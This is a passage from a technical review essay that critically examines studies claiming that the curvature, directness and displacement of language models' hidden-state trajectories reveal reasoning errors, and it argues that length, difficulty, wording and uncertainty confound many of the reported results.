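If Ana's solution went wrong at the fourth step, $n$ would be 3, and the wrong step's squared distance would on average be twice a correct step's. With ten correct steps, it would still be 22% larger on average. The teacher could therefore tell wrong steps from correct ones even if the hidden states contained no information about correctness.

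Real solutions could add to this effect. GeoReason counts every step after the first error as wrong, so the correct steps come first. If the states drift as a solution develops, later states will be further from the average of the early ones whether or not their steps contain errors.

The researchers' main conclusion is that the language models share a geometric signal. As evidence, they report that the teacher's AUROC stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 when they trained it on one model and tested it on another. But the bias from the center would also carry over between models, so it could account for some of this result. One could measure the bias by shuffling the states within each solution, leaving the labels in place, and checking how well the teacher still does.

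The student's AUROC was about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on other models. The coordinates of hidden states have different meanings in different models, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on one model's states to work on another's. The student's results on unfamiliar datasets are more worrying, because its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63 when the researchers tested it on a benchmark they had left out of training.

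A detector could also score well on HaluEval without detecting any failure of reasoning. The Adelaide researchers excluded it from their study after finding that a classifier given only the words of an answer, without their order, could tell right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.966. GeoReason's AUROC for individual steps on HaluEval was 0.94 for the teacher and 0.88 for the student, though the two tests are not identical.

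### Distance from correct reasoning

*REMA* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses position more simply, by measuring how far a wrong answer's state is from the states of correct answers. It averages the hidden states of each answer's tokens at every layer, then takes the average distance from each wrong answer to its five nearest correct answers. For comparison, it does the same for each correct answer without counting that answer as its own neighbor, which avoids the bias in GeoReason's teacher.

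Wrong answers were further away in all 27 combinations of model and task, by 21% to 73% on average. The tasks included mathematics, science questions, and questions about images and diagrams. Li and colleagues suggest that correct answers occupy a "reasoning manifold", a region with far fewer dimensions than the full space, and that failures leave it. They state that their measure describes position, not the shape of the trajectory.

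The difference could partly reflect how the answers were labeled. An answer counted as correct only if its text exactly matched the reference, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. By this standard, Qwen3-4B got only 22.3% of the GSM8K questions right, which seems far too low for a recent model on school mathematics. Some of the "wrong" answers may have contained the right number in an unexpected format, and an unusual format could also shift an answer's average hidden state.

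Li and colleagues also locate the start of each failure, which they take to be the first layer where a wrong answer's distance is more than two standard deviations above the average for correct answers. If the distances are normally distributed, about 2.3% of correct answers would cross this threshold at each layer. If the layers were also independent, about half of the correct answers would cross it somewhere in a 32-layer model. Neighboring layers are not independent, so the true share is probably lower, but without knowing that share we cannot tell how often the method finds a breaking point in sound reasoning.

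They also write that errors deviate further on harder tasks, citing a "negative" correlation between accuracy and relative distance. However, the coefficient they report is positive (0.598), and in their results relative distance rises with accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, had a relative distance of 0.73 on a visual task where it was 66.4% accurate and 0.21 on MATH, where it was 11.4% accurate. The correlation therefore does not support their explanation that correct reasoning on difficult tasks occupies a narrower region.

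### Whether the networks use curvature

The trained detectors show that hidden states and their updates carry information about whether an answer is correct. That information may not be in the shape of the path, because a network that reads every update can learn about step length, position and subject matter as well as turning. The network of Damirchi and colleagues could also learn to detect toxic language, which suggests that it picks up whatever features predict the labels. The detectors' success therefore doesn't establish that the simple measures were too crude to detect a signal in the path's shape.

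One experiment helps put an upper limit on how much turning could matter. It used a network that processes each update separately and averages the results, so the network has the direction and length of every update but not their order. It therefore cannot calculate turning angles, which depend on which update follows which. Its average accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks was 73.2%, 72.8% and 72.7% for three training sets, compared with 79.3%, 76.3% and 76.8% for the LSTM. Order therefore seems to add about 4 to 6 points. Turning may account for only part of this gain, because other information, such as word order, also depends on the order of the updates.

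*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* tests the role of step length by scaling every update to length 1, which leaves the turning angles unchanged, and retraining the motion reader. After training on ARC-Challenge, the reader's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 64.9% to 53.7%. After training on ARC-Easy, it barely changed (71.7% and 71.6%). Step length therefore seems to matter only after training on ARC-Challenge, which fits the finding that velocity was the best of the six simple measures but not a consistent one.

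GeoReason comes closest to using curvature directly, since the update cosine is one of its teacher's features. But its main results are for all the features combined, and the student receives only raw states when it evaluates a solution.

Researchers could test curvature itself by giving the same LSTM only the step lengths and turning angles, in order. If it did nearly as well as the full network, the shape of the path would be a plausible source of the signal, and the simple averages would have failed because they discarded the order of the steps. If it did much worse, the signal would depend on position or direction of movement, which these inputs leave out.

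Both Adelaide studies test their detectors only on choosing among supplied answers. Because the candidates answer the same question, differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the result. But choosing among answers is easier than deciding whether a single answer is right. For example, a detector might score the right and wrong answers to one question 0.9 and 0.85, and those to another 0.3 and 0.2. It would choose correctly both times, but a threshold of 0.5 would accept the wrong answer to the first question and reject the right answer to the second.

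The models also did not write the answers themselves, and Damirchi and colleagues leave self-generated reasoning to future work. When a model reads "32" after Ana's problem, its hidden states may reflect a mismatch between the number and the problem. If the model instead writes "32" after a mistaken calculation, its hidden states may reflect no such mismatch, because the number follows from the steps it has just written. A detector that relies on this mismatch could work well on answers the model reads but miss errors in those it writes.

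## The view that bending reflects something other than correctness

A path may bend more in wrong answers simply because models make more mistakes on hard or unpredictable material, and such material may itself increase the bending. Studies that did not consider correctness have found that curvature varies with how predictable a text is, how sure the model is of its next word, the logical form of an argument, the wording of a prompt and the type of task.

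### Predictable text follows straighter paths

This line of research began with vision. The pixels of a film change in complicated ways from frame to frame, so it is hard to predict the next frame from the raw images. Prediction would be easier if the brain represented the frames as points closer to a straight line, because it could then continue the line. There is some evidence that the brain straightens videos in this way. For six natural videos, *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories* reports that the path in people's perception was straighter than the path through the images, by a median of 40 to 59 degrees depending on the part of the visual field.

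Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, traced a path through the hidden states of a sentence's successive tokens at each transformer layer and averaged its turning angles. The average angle was near chance level in the early layers and fell to a minimum in the middle ones, particularly for predictable sentences. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, found a comparable pattern in brain scans of people listening to speech. The paths were most curved in lower-level auditory areas and became straighter further up the hierarchy.

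The usual explanation is that straight paths let a model predict the next token by linear extrapolation, which means repeating the last update. That would take much straighter paths than the word "straightening" suggests. If every update has length 1 and the path turns by an angle $\theta$, repeating the last update misses the next state by

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$$

while predicting no movement at all misses it by 1. Extrapolation is the better guess only for turns of less than 60 degrees, and unrelated states turn by about 120.

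Paths could also become straighter because neighboring states become more alike. Tokens in the same sentence share a context, and the states in the middle layers probably carry more of that context than the starting vectors do. The formula $-(1-\rho)/2$ for the update cosine implies that raising the correlation $\rho$ between neighbors from 0 to 0.8 lowers the turning angle from 120 to 96 degrees, even though the path has no tendency to continue in any direction. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) fits this second explanation better. It found that recent movement of the hidden states helps predict how much effort human readers need to process a word, even after accounting for how improbable the word is. But at the layer relevant to the model's own predictions, the direction of movement hardly persisted from one word to the next.

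### The effect depends on what the text asks for

Straightening is not a general sign that a model is doing well, either. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma-2-27B before any chat training. On 600 story passages, the paths straightened most in layers 15 to 25, and much less when they shuffled the tokens. They then tested whether paths also straighten as the model picks up a pattern within a single prompt.

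In one task, the researchers placed 36 common words on a 6-by-6 grid and gave the model a long random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. They measured the hidden-state path over a new five-word walk, either near the start of the text or after about 1,000 tokens. With the longer context, the model gave higher scores to neighboring words on the grid, and the path was straighter. A harder version used a hidden grid where each position could produce any of four related words. Other tasks used question-and-answer pairs, such as countries and their capitals, or multiple-choice riddles.

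The effect sizes below are differences between averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

| Part of the text | Comparison | Change in the path | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on the word grid | Short and long context | Straighter | 0.75 |
| Walk on the hidden grid | Short and long context | Straighter | 1.16 |
| Questions naming a country | First and second question | More bent | 2.18 |
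| Answers naming the capital | Increasing number of examples | No significant change | – |
| Answer options in riddles | No examples and eight examples | Straighter | 1.8 |
| Answers to riddles | No examples and eight examples | More bent | 1.0 |

The results for capitals include only cases that the model answered correctly, so the model could learn the task and answer correctly without the answer's path straightening. On the riddles, worked examples even made the path more bent, though such examples usually help a model. A monitor that treated bending as a warning would have predicted failure more strongly as the model received more help.

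An answer such as "(E)" has only a few tokens, so its average curvature depends on very few angles. Hosseini and colleagues also used only one family of models. Still, averaging over the whole text would mix the question, the answer options and the answer, whose curvature changed in different directions.

Punctuation may also affect curvature. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that paths straighten briefly at the last word of a sentence and that the updates between tokens are largest immediately afterward. A solution written in many short sentences has more sentence boundaries than one written in a few long ones. This could particularly affect extrinsic curvature, which rises when a long update follows a short one.

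### Curvature and uncertainty about the next word

If predictable text makes straighter paths, a bend might show that the model is unsure what comes next. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested this in a paper published at ICML. They measured uncertainty by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. For each token in a text, they averaged the three most recent turning angles and compared this average with the entropy of the next-token prediction.

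The experiments ran GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Pythia-2.8B on story passages and 5,815 sentences of 10 to 30 tokens, none of which the models had generated. In both models, sharper bends correlated with higher entropy, most strongly around the middle layers, where the paths were straightest. In those layers, curvature also predicted entropy better than the length of the states or of the updates did.

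The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature explained about 2% of the variation in entropy. If we picked two tokens at random and guessed that the one with the sharper recent bends had the more uncertain prediction, we would be right about 55% of the time, assuming both quantities follow bell curves.

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model during training, so King and colleagues could check when the link between curvature and entropy appeared. At first, the paths bent sharply in all layers and curvature correlated only weakly with entropy. After about 0.7% of the training run, or roughly 2 billion tokens, the paths became much straighter and the correlation rose. This timing fits the idea that the straightening and the stronger correlation are related, but a model learns a great deal in that period, so both could result from something else.

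### Nudging the path

To test for a causal link between curvature and entropy, King and colleagues nudged a token's hidden state in a middle layer and let the model finish its computation. Each nudge was a fifth as long as the step to the next token's state. They tried 300 random nudges of each of five kinds on every token and checked whether changes in curvature went with changes in entropy.

The first kind of nudge could point in any direction. The second was confined to a random plane, and the third to the plane in which hidden states vary most across the data. None of these showed a reliable relationship between bending and entropy. Nudges along the main directions of the passage's own updates did show one, and so did nudges in the plane of the last two updates, which had the largest effect. The researchers conclude that entropy responds to bends along the model's own path but not to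 bends in other directions.

But this contrast could arise even if bends mattered equally in all five cases. A hidden state in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 numbers, and a small nudge changes the turning angle in essentially one direction only. Typically about 1/40 of a random nudge's length lies along that direction, and the rest can affect entropy in unrelated ways. If entropy were equally sensitive to all 1,600 directions, its correlation with curvature would be 0.025 for unrestricted nudges and 0.71 for nudges in the plane of the last two updates. King and colleagues matched the five kinds of nudge for how much they changed curvature, but this does not remove the unrelated effects.

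The positive result is more informative because it suggests that moving a state to straighten the path tends to make the model more certain. However, each move changes the state's position as well as the angle, so the change in entropy may come from the position.

In Pythia's late layers, the relationship reversed, and nudges that sharpened the bend lowered entropy. King and colleagues gave this result little weight because those nudges also scrambled the order of the likely next tokens. The reversal still matters for work on reasoning failure because Jiang and colleagues measured curvature at the final layer, where a bend may not reflect uncertainty as it seems to in the middle layers.

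### Training a model to have straighter paths

King and colleagues also trained small 12-layer models from scratch on 100 million tokens. They penalized sharp turns in layers 7 and 8 in some models, rewarded them in others, and did neither in the rest. They trained each version three times. The penalty lowered entropy on all three test sets, and the reward raised it on two of the three.

These effects were small, and the researchers measured them only on sentences whose paths had become straighter under the penalty and more bent under the reward. A model's loss on new text measures how much probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next, and this loss was similar for all three versions. The models with straighter paths were therefore slightly more confident, as their lower entropy shows, but apparently no more accurate. We would expect this if bending in these layers reflects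 confidence more than correctness, although predicting the next word is a different task from solving a problem.

### The same argument in different words

Zhou and colleagues, who trace paths across reasoning steps, provide the strongest evidence that curvature follows the content of reasoning. They had GPT-5 write 30 deductions of 8 to 16 steps each and then rewrite each one for 20 topics, such as weather and sports, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. If the paths followed only the topic, two texts about weather would have similar paths even when their arguments differed.

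They compared pairs of texts that shared a logical form, a topic or a language. For positions and updates, the similarity is an average cosine. For curvature, it is the correlation between the Menger curvatures along the two paths. These are the results for Qwen3 0.6B:

| What the texts share | Position | Updates | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
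| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logical form, with the steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A path's position depends mostly on the text's language, but its curvature depends much more on the argument's logical form. The pattern was similar in the other five models, where curvature correlations were 0.46 to 0.58 between texts that shared a logical form and at most 0.17 between texts that shared a language or topic.

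The matching texts may share step lengths as well as logic, since a short step such as "therefore it will rain" is probably short in every version. Each point is the average over all the tokens in a step, so step length could affect the distances between points and therefore the Menger curvature. Shuffling the steps doesn't rule this out, because it disrupts both the argument and the match in step lengths. One could test for this by comparing different deductions whose steps have the same lengths.

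A correlation also ignores the overall level of curvature. Two paths with curvatures of 1, 2, 1 and 10, 20, 10 have a correlation of 1. The results therefore show that the bends fall in similar places, but not that some kinds of argument bend more than others. The results still complicate the search for errors. Suppose one student solves Ana's problem by adding up the purchases and another subtracts each purchase from 50 dollars in turn. Both are right, but a model's paths for the two solutions might well bend in different places because the arguments have different forms.

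### Emotional tone

The remaining studies follow paths across layers. Manson tested whether these paths bend more when a prompt raises what he calls a concern, such as an emotional or moral one. He wrote 20 sets of five prompts. Each set had one neutral version and four that varied in tone and strength. For example, one neutral prompt was "Before presenting your findings, practice your delivery repeatedly", and the other versions replaced "repeatedly" with "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately".

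The average curvature hardly changed. In LLaMA3.2-3b, it was 0.9% higher for strongly negative prompts than for neutral ones and 0.7% higher for strongly positive ones. In Gemma3-1b, it was about 1% higher for strongly negative prompts and slightly lower for strongly positive ones.

Manson also compared each prompt with its neutral version at every token and layer, and averaged the absolute differences. In LLaMA, the average difference was about 8% of the neutral average for moderately positive prompts and 11% for strongly positive ones (p = 0.006). He ran eight comparisons of moderate and strong prompts, covering two models, two measures and two tones. The only other comparison with a p-value below 0.05 was for the distance moved between layers, also in LLaMA with positive prompts.

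An absolute difference is above zero whenever a new word changes the path, so a nonzero difference doesn't by itself show that emotion caused the change. Replacing "repeatedly" with "regularly" would also change the path. Manson acknowledges that he did not test such neutral replacements, or whether the changes in curvature affected what the models wrote. His study is better evidence that curvature is sensitive to wording than that it is sensitive to concern.

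### Type of task

Pandey and colleagues report a much larger effect. They gave three small models 30 prompts of each of five types. The average turning angle across layers was about 41 to 48 degrees for multi-step reasoning, depending on the model, 31 to 35 for analogies, and 15 to 18 for simple rewordings. The effect size between reasoning and rewordings was above 1.8 in every model.

The researchers suggest that curvature could be used to estimate a task's difficulty without labels. This suggestion calls for caution because they state that the prompts had 5 to 15 tokens, but do not report matching the types of prompt for length. They also used the state of one token for single-word concepts and the average over all tokens for longer prompts. Their example of a rewording is "cat" and "a cat", so the rewordings may have been shorter than the reasoning prompts, and some of their paths may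 have come from one token rather than an average.

In models with random weights, the difference nearly disappeared, falling below 0.05 radians, so averaging over more tokens probably does not create the bends automatically. But a trained model may process short and long prompts differently for reasons other than difficulty. A ratio in a figure about ambiguous words also comes from "mock data", according to its caption. That figure does not concern curvature, but the caption is another reason to want an independent replication.

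Pandey and colleagues measured the models' states while the models read the prompts, and did not check whether the models could solve the problems. They therefore found the difference between types of task without comparing right and wrong answers.

### When a correct answer bends more than a wrong one

If difficulty increases bending, a hard problem solved correctly may have a more bent path than an easy one answered wrongly. Pandey and colleagues found a gap of 25 to 31 degrees between reasoning and rewordings, while Liang and colleagues found a gap of only 2 to 9 degrees between successful and failed episodes. The comparison is rough because the paths run across layers in one case and conversation turns in the other, but it suggests that the type of task could easily affect bending more than the outcome does.

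Difficulty could also make curvature look like a good error detector even if curvature contains no information about errors beyond difficulty. Suppose paths turn by an average of 60 degrees on easy problems and 70 on hard ones, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose also that half of the problems are easy, and that the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right.

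In this example, a correct solution to a hard problem would bend more than a wrong solution to an easy one 92% of the time. Wrong answers would still bend more on average, because most of them are answers to hard problems. Curvature would separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.70 across all the problems, but 0.50 within the easy problems or within the hard ones.

Many of the AUROCs that Jiang and colleagues report for curvature alone are close to 0.70. These values don't show that difficulty explains the result, but the study's check doesn't fully rule it out. The check sorted questions by the number of steps in a reference solution, which is an imperfect measure of how hard a question is for a particular model. Hard questions also tend to produce longer solutions, and length needs a separate correction.

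### If uncertainty often accompanies error

Someone who favors curvature as a warning sign could accept all of this and reply that uncertainty is also a warning sign. A model is probably more likely to be wrong when its next-token predictions are uncertain, so a measure of uncertainty should detect some errors, as entropy did for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on Social IQA.

The correlation of 0.15 between curvature and entropy doesn't settle whether this would work for whole solutions, because averaging over many tokens can make a weak correlation much stronger. If the correlation exists only because some solutions have both higher curvature and higher entropy throughout, the correlation between the averages could be about 0.9 for solutions of 60 tokens. If it holds only from one token to the next within each solution, averaging would leave it at about 0.15. King and colleagues studied individual tokens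 in texts that the models had not written, so their result does not show which case is closer to the truth.

Even a strong correlation with correctness wouldn't show that curvature is worth measuring instead of entropy, which is easier to obtain. Results from existing detectors don't show this either. TRACED beat a baseline built from token probabilities, but it used other inputs besides curvature. The geometric terms in CoT-Kinetics often added almost nothing to entropy.

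Uncertainty and error also do not always occur together. A model might give the wrong price for Ana's pens with high confidence, or it might be unsure whether to begin the next sentence with "so" or "therefore", which makes no difference to the answer. King and colleagues similarly point out that entropy can be the same whether a model is choosing between "happy" and "glad" or between "happy" and "expired".

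Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting many attempts at the same question and comparing correct and incorrect ones with similar average entropy. If the trajectories of the incorrect attempts still bent more sharply, bending would reflect something about error besides the model's uncertainty. Researchers could also compare only confident attempts, where the two explanations' predictions differ most clearly. If bending reflects uncertainty, the trajectories of confident errors should be about as straight as those of confident correct answers. Another test would be to straighten the trajectories and measure whether the answers become more accurate or the model only becomes more confident in them.

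## Whether output length explains the differences

Models tend to write more when a problem is hard, and wrong answers are often longer than right ones. Liang and colleagues observed that failed episodes were systematically longer than successful ones, because the agents retried actions, stalled and went back and forth with the customer. Some measures of a path's shape change with the number of points on it, whatever the points represent, so a wrong answer could seem to advance less simply because it is longer.

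### What length does to a path

Directness is the net displacement divided by the total length of the path. Suppose that a path has $T$ updates, each of length $s$ and each in a random direction. The path's total length is $sT$. Its squared net displacement is the sum of the $T$ squared updates, plus products of different updates, which average zero. The net displacement is therefore about $s\sqrt{T}$, and

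$$\text{directness} \approx \frac{s\sqrt{T}}{sT} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

This gives 0.05 for 400 steps and 0.025 for 1,600. The longer path seems half as direct, although both follow the same rule. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that ecologists who track animal movements know this problem well.

Directness falls even faster if the states are independent points scattered around a fixed average. Any two states are then about equally far apart, so the distance from first to last is about one step length, and directness is about $1/T$.

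If the path has a steady drift as well as random movement, directness eventually levels off. Writing $c$ for the average update cosine, it is about

$$\sqrt{c + \frac{1-c}{T}}$$

| Kind of path | Directness, 400 steps | Directness, 1,600 steps | Average turning angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent states around an average | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 120° |
| Random walk | 0.05 | 0.025 | 90° |
| Random walk with slight drift ($c$ = 0.01) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 89.4° |
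| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 0° |

The average turning angle is the same for both lengths. For the random walk, the sum of the angles grows from about 36,000 degrees to 144,000, but dividing by the number of angles removes this effect. The average can still vary with length for other reasons, such as differences in what the model writes. If the trajectory bends more when the model checks its work, and only long answers include much checking, long answers will have a higher average.

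In TRACED, Jiang and colleagues measure progress as net displacement per token, which has the same problem as directness. It equals directness multiplied by the average step length, so for a random walk it falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $T$ would remove the effect of length only if displacement grew in proportion to $T$. In their measurements, displacement grows more slowly, roughly as $T^{0.82}$ in correct solutions and $T^{0.53}$ in incorrect ones. A solution four times as long therefore has about 22% less displacement per token if it is correct and 48% less if it is incorrect.

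### Correcting for length

Gjølbye and colleagues designed their study to address this problem. They used 500 competitive-programming problems from Codeforces, 500 problems from MATH, and 500 satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. They compared six reasoning models with five chat models from the same families, such as R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the reasoning models share a baseline. Each model attempted every problem at least five times.

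To estimate how hard each problem was, they recorded how often 32 models solved it and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the problem, and if its ability is higher by 2, it has an 88% chance. $b_i$ is probably a better measure of difficulty for language models than the number of steps in a reference solution, because it depends on how often models fail. The estimates correlated moderately (0.42 to 0.56) with existing labels, such as Codeforces ratings.

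The length correction then works as follows. For each model and layer, the researchers average directness over the attempts at a problem and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the average number of tokens, $N$:

$$\text{directness} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N + \text{residual}$$

The residual is the corrected directness. If the line predicts a directness of 0.040 for a problem, given the length of its answers, and those answers average 0.046, the problem's corrected directness is +0.006. The last step is to use a rank correlation to check whether harder problems have higher or lower corrected directness. A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values.

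On competitive programming, the correction reversed the result. Before it, harder problems had much less direct paths in the reasoning models, with a median correlation of −0.73. Afterward, the median was +0.41, so harder problems had more direct paths than their length would predict. These are the median correlations after correction:

| Problems | Reasoning models | Baselines | Reasoning models, correct answers only | Reasoning models, wrong answers only |
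|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 | +0.51 | +0.31 |

The programming result holds at all five layers that Gjølbye and colleagues sampled, with correlations from +0.26 to +0.48. In mathematics, little of the relationship remains after the correction. They write that the relationship reverses in all three domains, but this overstates the mathematics result. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, the correlation only weakened from −0.52 to −0.26.

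It is also unclear whether reasoning training explains the contrast with the baselines in programming. The reasoning models mark where their thinking ends, but the baselines do not, so the researchers analyzed only the baselines' text before the first block of code. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this was typically the first 38% of the output. Moving the cutoff changed the baselines' correlations by 0.09 on average, too little to explain the whole gap. But a relationship with difficulty may be harder to detect in a short introduction to code.

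### How much depends on the formula

The corrected correlation depends on how length is corrected for. Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives to their main method: fitting directness to $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $\log N$, taking the logarithm of directness as well as length, and comparing problems within groups of similar length. They then checked whether each alternative gave the highest corrected correlations to the same models as the main method did. The agreement was +0.96 for the $1/\sqrt{N}$ fit, about zero (−0.003) when they took both logarithms, and −0.62 when they grouped problems by length.

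The second alternative is arguably the best of the four, because a random walk has a directness of $1/\sqrt{T}$ and independent states have a directness of $1/T$, and both become exact straight lines when we take logarithms on both sides. The main method, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of length, fits neither exactly. If we apply it to random walks of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps, the longest walk has a directness of 0.025 against a prediction of 0.019. The shortest walk also lies above the line, and the middle three lie below it. The longest answers would thus seem unusually direct even though only their length differed. The researchers checked for leftover length dependence with a rank correlation and found little for directness, but this check would barely detect such a pattern, since the rank correlation in the five-walk example is only −0.1.

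Gjølbye and colleagues say that the gap between reasoning models and baselines remains under all four methods, which is hard to reconcile with an agreement of −0.62. If that figure covers all eleven models on programming, and every reasoning model ranked above every baseline under both methods, the agreement would be at least 0.5. The groups may overlap more under the third alternative, or the figure may cover a different set of results.

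Averaging over attempts could also create a positive correlation. Suppose the paths are random walks and all attempts at one problem take 1,600 steps, giving a directness of 0.025. Attempts at another problem take either 400 or 2,800 steps, equally often. The average length is still 1,600, but the average directness is 0.034, because the short attempts raise it more than the long ones lower it. If answers to hard problems vary more in length, which seems plausible, hard problems will have higher corrected directness for this reason alone. Fitting the line to individual attempts instead of averages would avoid this.

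The simpler finding that raw directness depends heavily on length still holds, but the size and even the sign of the relationship that remains after accounting for length are less certain.

The researchers also measured curvature variability, the standard deviation of the Menger curvature along a path, which shows how unevenly the path bends. On programming problems, its corrected correlation with difficulty had a median of −0.52 in the reasoning models and −0.02 in the baselines, so the reasoning models' paths bent more evenly on harder problems. The effects in mathematics were small, and in satisfiability the median was −0.07 for both groups.

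The four correction methods rank the models more similarly on curvature variability than on directness. But the median for reasoning models on programming ranged from −0.50 to −0.02 across the four methods, so one of them removed the effect almost completely. Under the main method, a moderate negative relationship with length also remained after the correction. Because harder problems have longer answers, part of the −0.52 could still be due to length.

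Length also affects other measures, such as the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variation in a path's states. On programming, the median correlation between this number and difficulty in the reasoning models fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after the correction for length.

### Difficulty is not the same as error

These correlations describe how paths change with problem difficulty, not whether they differ between right and wrong answers. Gjølbye and colleagues say that their corrected measures are not a direct measure of reasoning quality.

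They repeat the analysis separately for correct and wrong answers, which is the closest they come to studying error. On programming, the correlation in the reasoning models was +0.40 among correct answers and only +0.10 among wrong ones. So the relationship is not just a side effect of mixing right and wrong answers, although it nearly disappears when the model fails. These correlations don't show whether a wrong answer is less direct than a correct one of the same length, because they would be the same whichever group had the higher average directness, or if the averages were equal.

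Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same programming problem, with a correction for the length of each attempt, could answer this question by controlling for difficulty and length together. For each reasoning model, the number of problems with at least one correct answer and the number with at least one wrong answer add up to well over 500, so around 200 problems per model seem to have had both. The researchers have published the hidden states, about 3 terabytes of data, so others could make this comparison.

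Their analysis of the text raises a further problem for the idea that hesitation makes a path less direct. Three small language models labeled each sentence of the programming solutions, for example as changing strategy or expressing doubt. In the four models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, changes of strategy statistically accounted for 71% to 145% of the link between difficulty and corrected directness, and expressions of doubt for 91% to 141%. (A share can exceed 100% when the rest of the link runs in the opposite direction.) If solutions to harder problems contain more such sentences at a given length, as seems likely, then more doubt and changes of strategy go with more direct paths. The hesitation loops that Jiang and colleagues describe should make paths less direct.

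The pattern did not hold in Phi-4-Reasoning, where checking results was the strongest factor and expressing doubt had almost no effect. The researchers also divided the solutions into windows of 100 tokens, so that every path had the same length. In five of seven models, windows with many changes of strategy differed significantly in directness from windows with few, but the differences were small.

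### Does TRACED survive a comparison at equal length?

Jiang and colleagues report two results that might answer the objection about length. In one, TRACED works about equally well on easy, medium and hard questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.775 for questions with up to four steps, 0.748 for five to eight, and 0.766 for more than eight. They conclude that the method does not depend on the complexity or length of the reasoning.

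But the steps come from a reference solution, which a language model rewrote with a blank line between steps. Ana's problem would count as four steps whether the model being tested wrote 60 tokens or 600, so wrong answers could still be much longer than right ones within each group.

We would also expect a stable AUROC if the method measured only length. Suppose that in all three groups, wrong answers are typically twice as long as right ones, about two-thirds of the answers of each kind are within a factor of two of that kind's typical length, and lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Ranking answers from shortest to longest would then give an AUROC of 0.76 in each group. These assumptions are only illustrative, since the paper does not report how the lengths of right and wrong answers differ.

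The growth rates are better evidence that length alone doesn't explain the differences. In Jiang and colleagues' theory, displacement grows in proportion to length in correct reasoning and with the square root of length in incorrect reasoning, as in a random walk. To test this, they sampled 16 solutions to each question from DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, grouped them by number of tokens, and plotted average displacement against length on logarithmic scales. The slopes were about 0.82 for correct solutions and 0.53 for incorrect ones, so doubling the length multiplied displacement by about 1.77 and 1.44 respectively. If both kinds had the same displacement at 200 tokens, the correct ones would have moved more than twice as far by 3,200, and length can't explain that gap because the solutions being compared are equally long.

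The solutions compared may not have been of similar length. According to the appendix, the groups are centered 200 tokens apart, but each includes all solutions within 10,000 tokens of its center. The group at 200 tokens would then include solutions of up to 10,200 tokens, and neighboring groups would be almost identical. The 10,000 figure is probably a misprint, because such wide groups would make it hard to get a slope as steep as 0.82. The analysis also appears to pool questions from six benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues mention that displacements tend to be smaller in scientific reasoning than in stories. If the long incorrect solutions came mostly from science questions, their curve would be flatter for that reason.

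The large growth in displacement is also surprising. The method uses the hidden state just before the unembedding matrix, where models like Llama normally rescale the state to a roughly fixed size, and this limits how far apart two states can be. Yet a slope of 0.82 means that displacement grows about 36-fold between 200 and 16,000 tokens. The first and last states mainly reflect which token comes next, so we might expect them to be about as far apart in a short solution as in a long one. Displacement per token would then be roughly a constant divided by $T$, and ranking solutions by it would be almost the same as ranking them by length.

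The appendices do not include a test of the detector on right and wrong answers with the same number of tokens. None of the seven methods compared with TRACED is a simple token count. Leaving out unfinished solutions removes some of the longest failures, but the remaining right and wrong answers could still differ greatly in length.

The objection is weaker for TRACED's other feature, extrinsic curvature, which is an average over the path and need not change with length. Length could more easily explain displacement, the stronger of the two features.

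### Comparing conversations turn by turn

Liang and colleagues write that a longer trajectory is "mechanically more curved" and accumulates more variance whether or not the agent succeeds. They use exactly one hidden state per conversation turn and number the turns from the start, which they say removes the problem.

Their description fits the total amount of turning, but they measure the average update cosine, which does not automatically change with length. Using one state per turn also ensures that a long message counts no more than a short one. But episodes still differ in length, and the main comparison averages the cosine over each whole episode. Suppose the cosine is −0.10 for the first ten bends of every episode and −0.20 after that, perhaps because conversations become more repetitive. A successful episode with ten bends would average −0.10, and a failed one with 20 would average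 −0.15. That 0.05 difference is about what they found in the Math task and in the Airline task with Qwen3-14B, yet the two episodes in this example do not differ at any bend they both reach.

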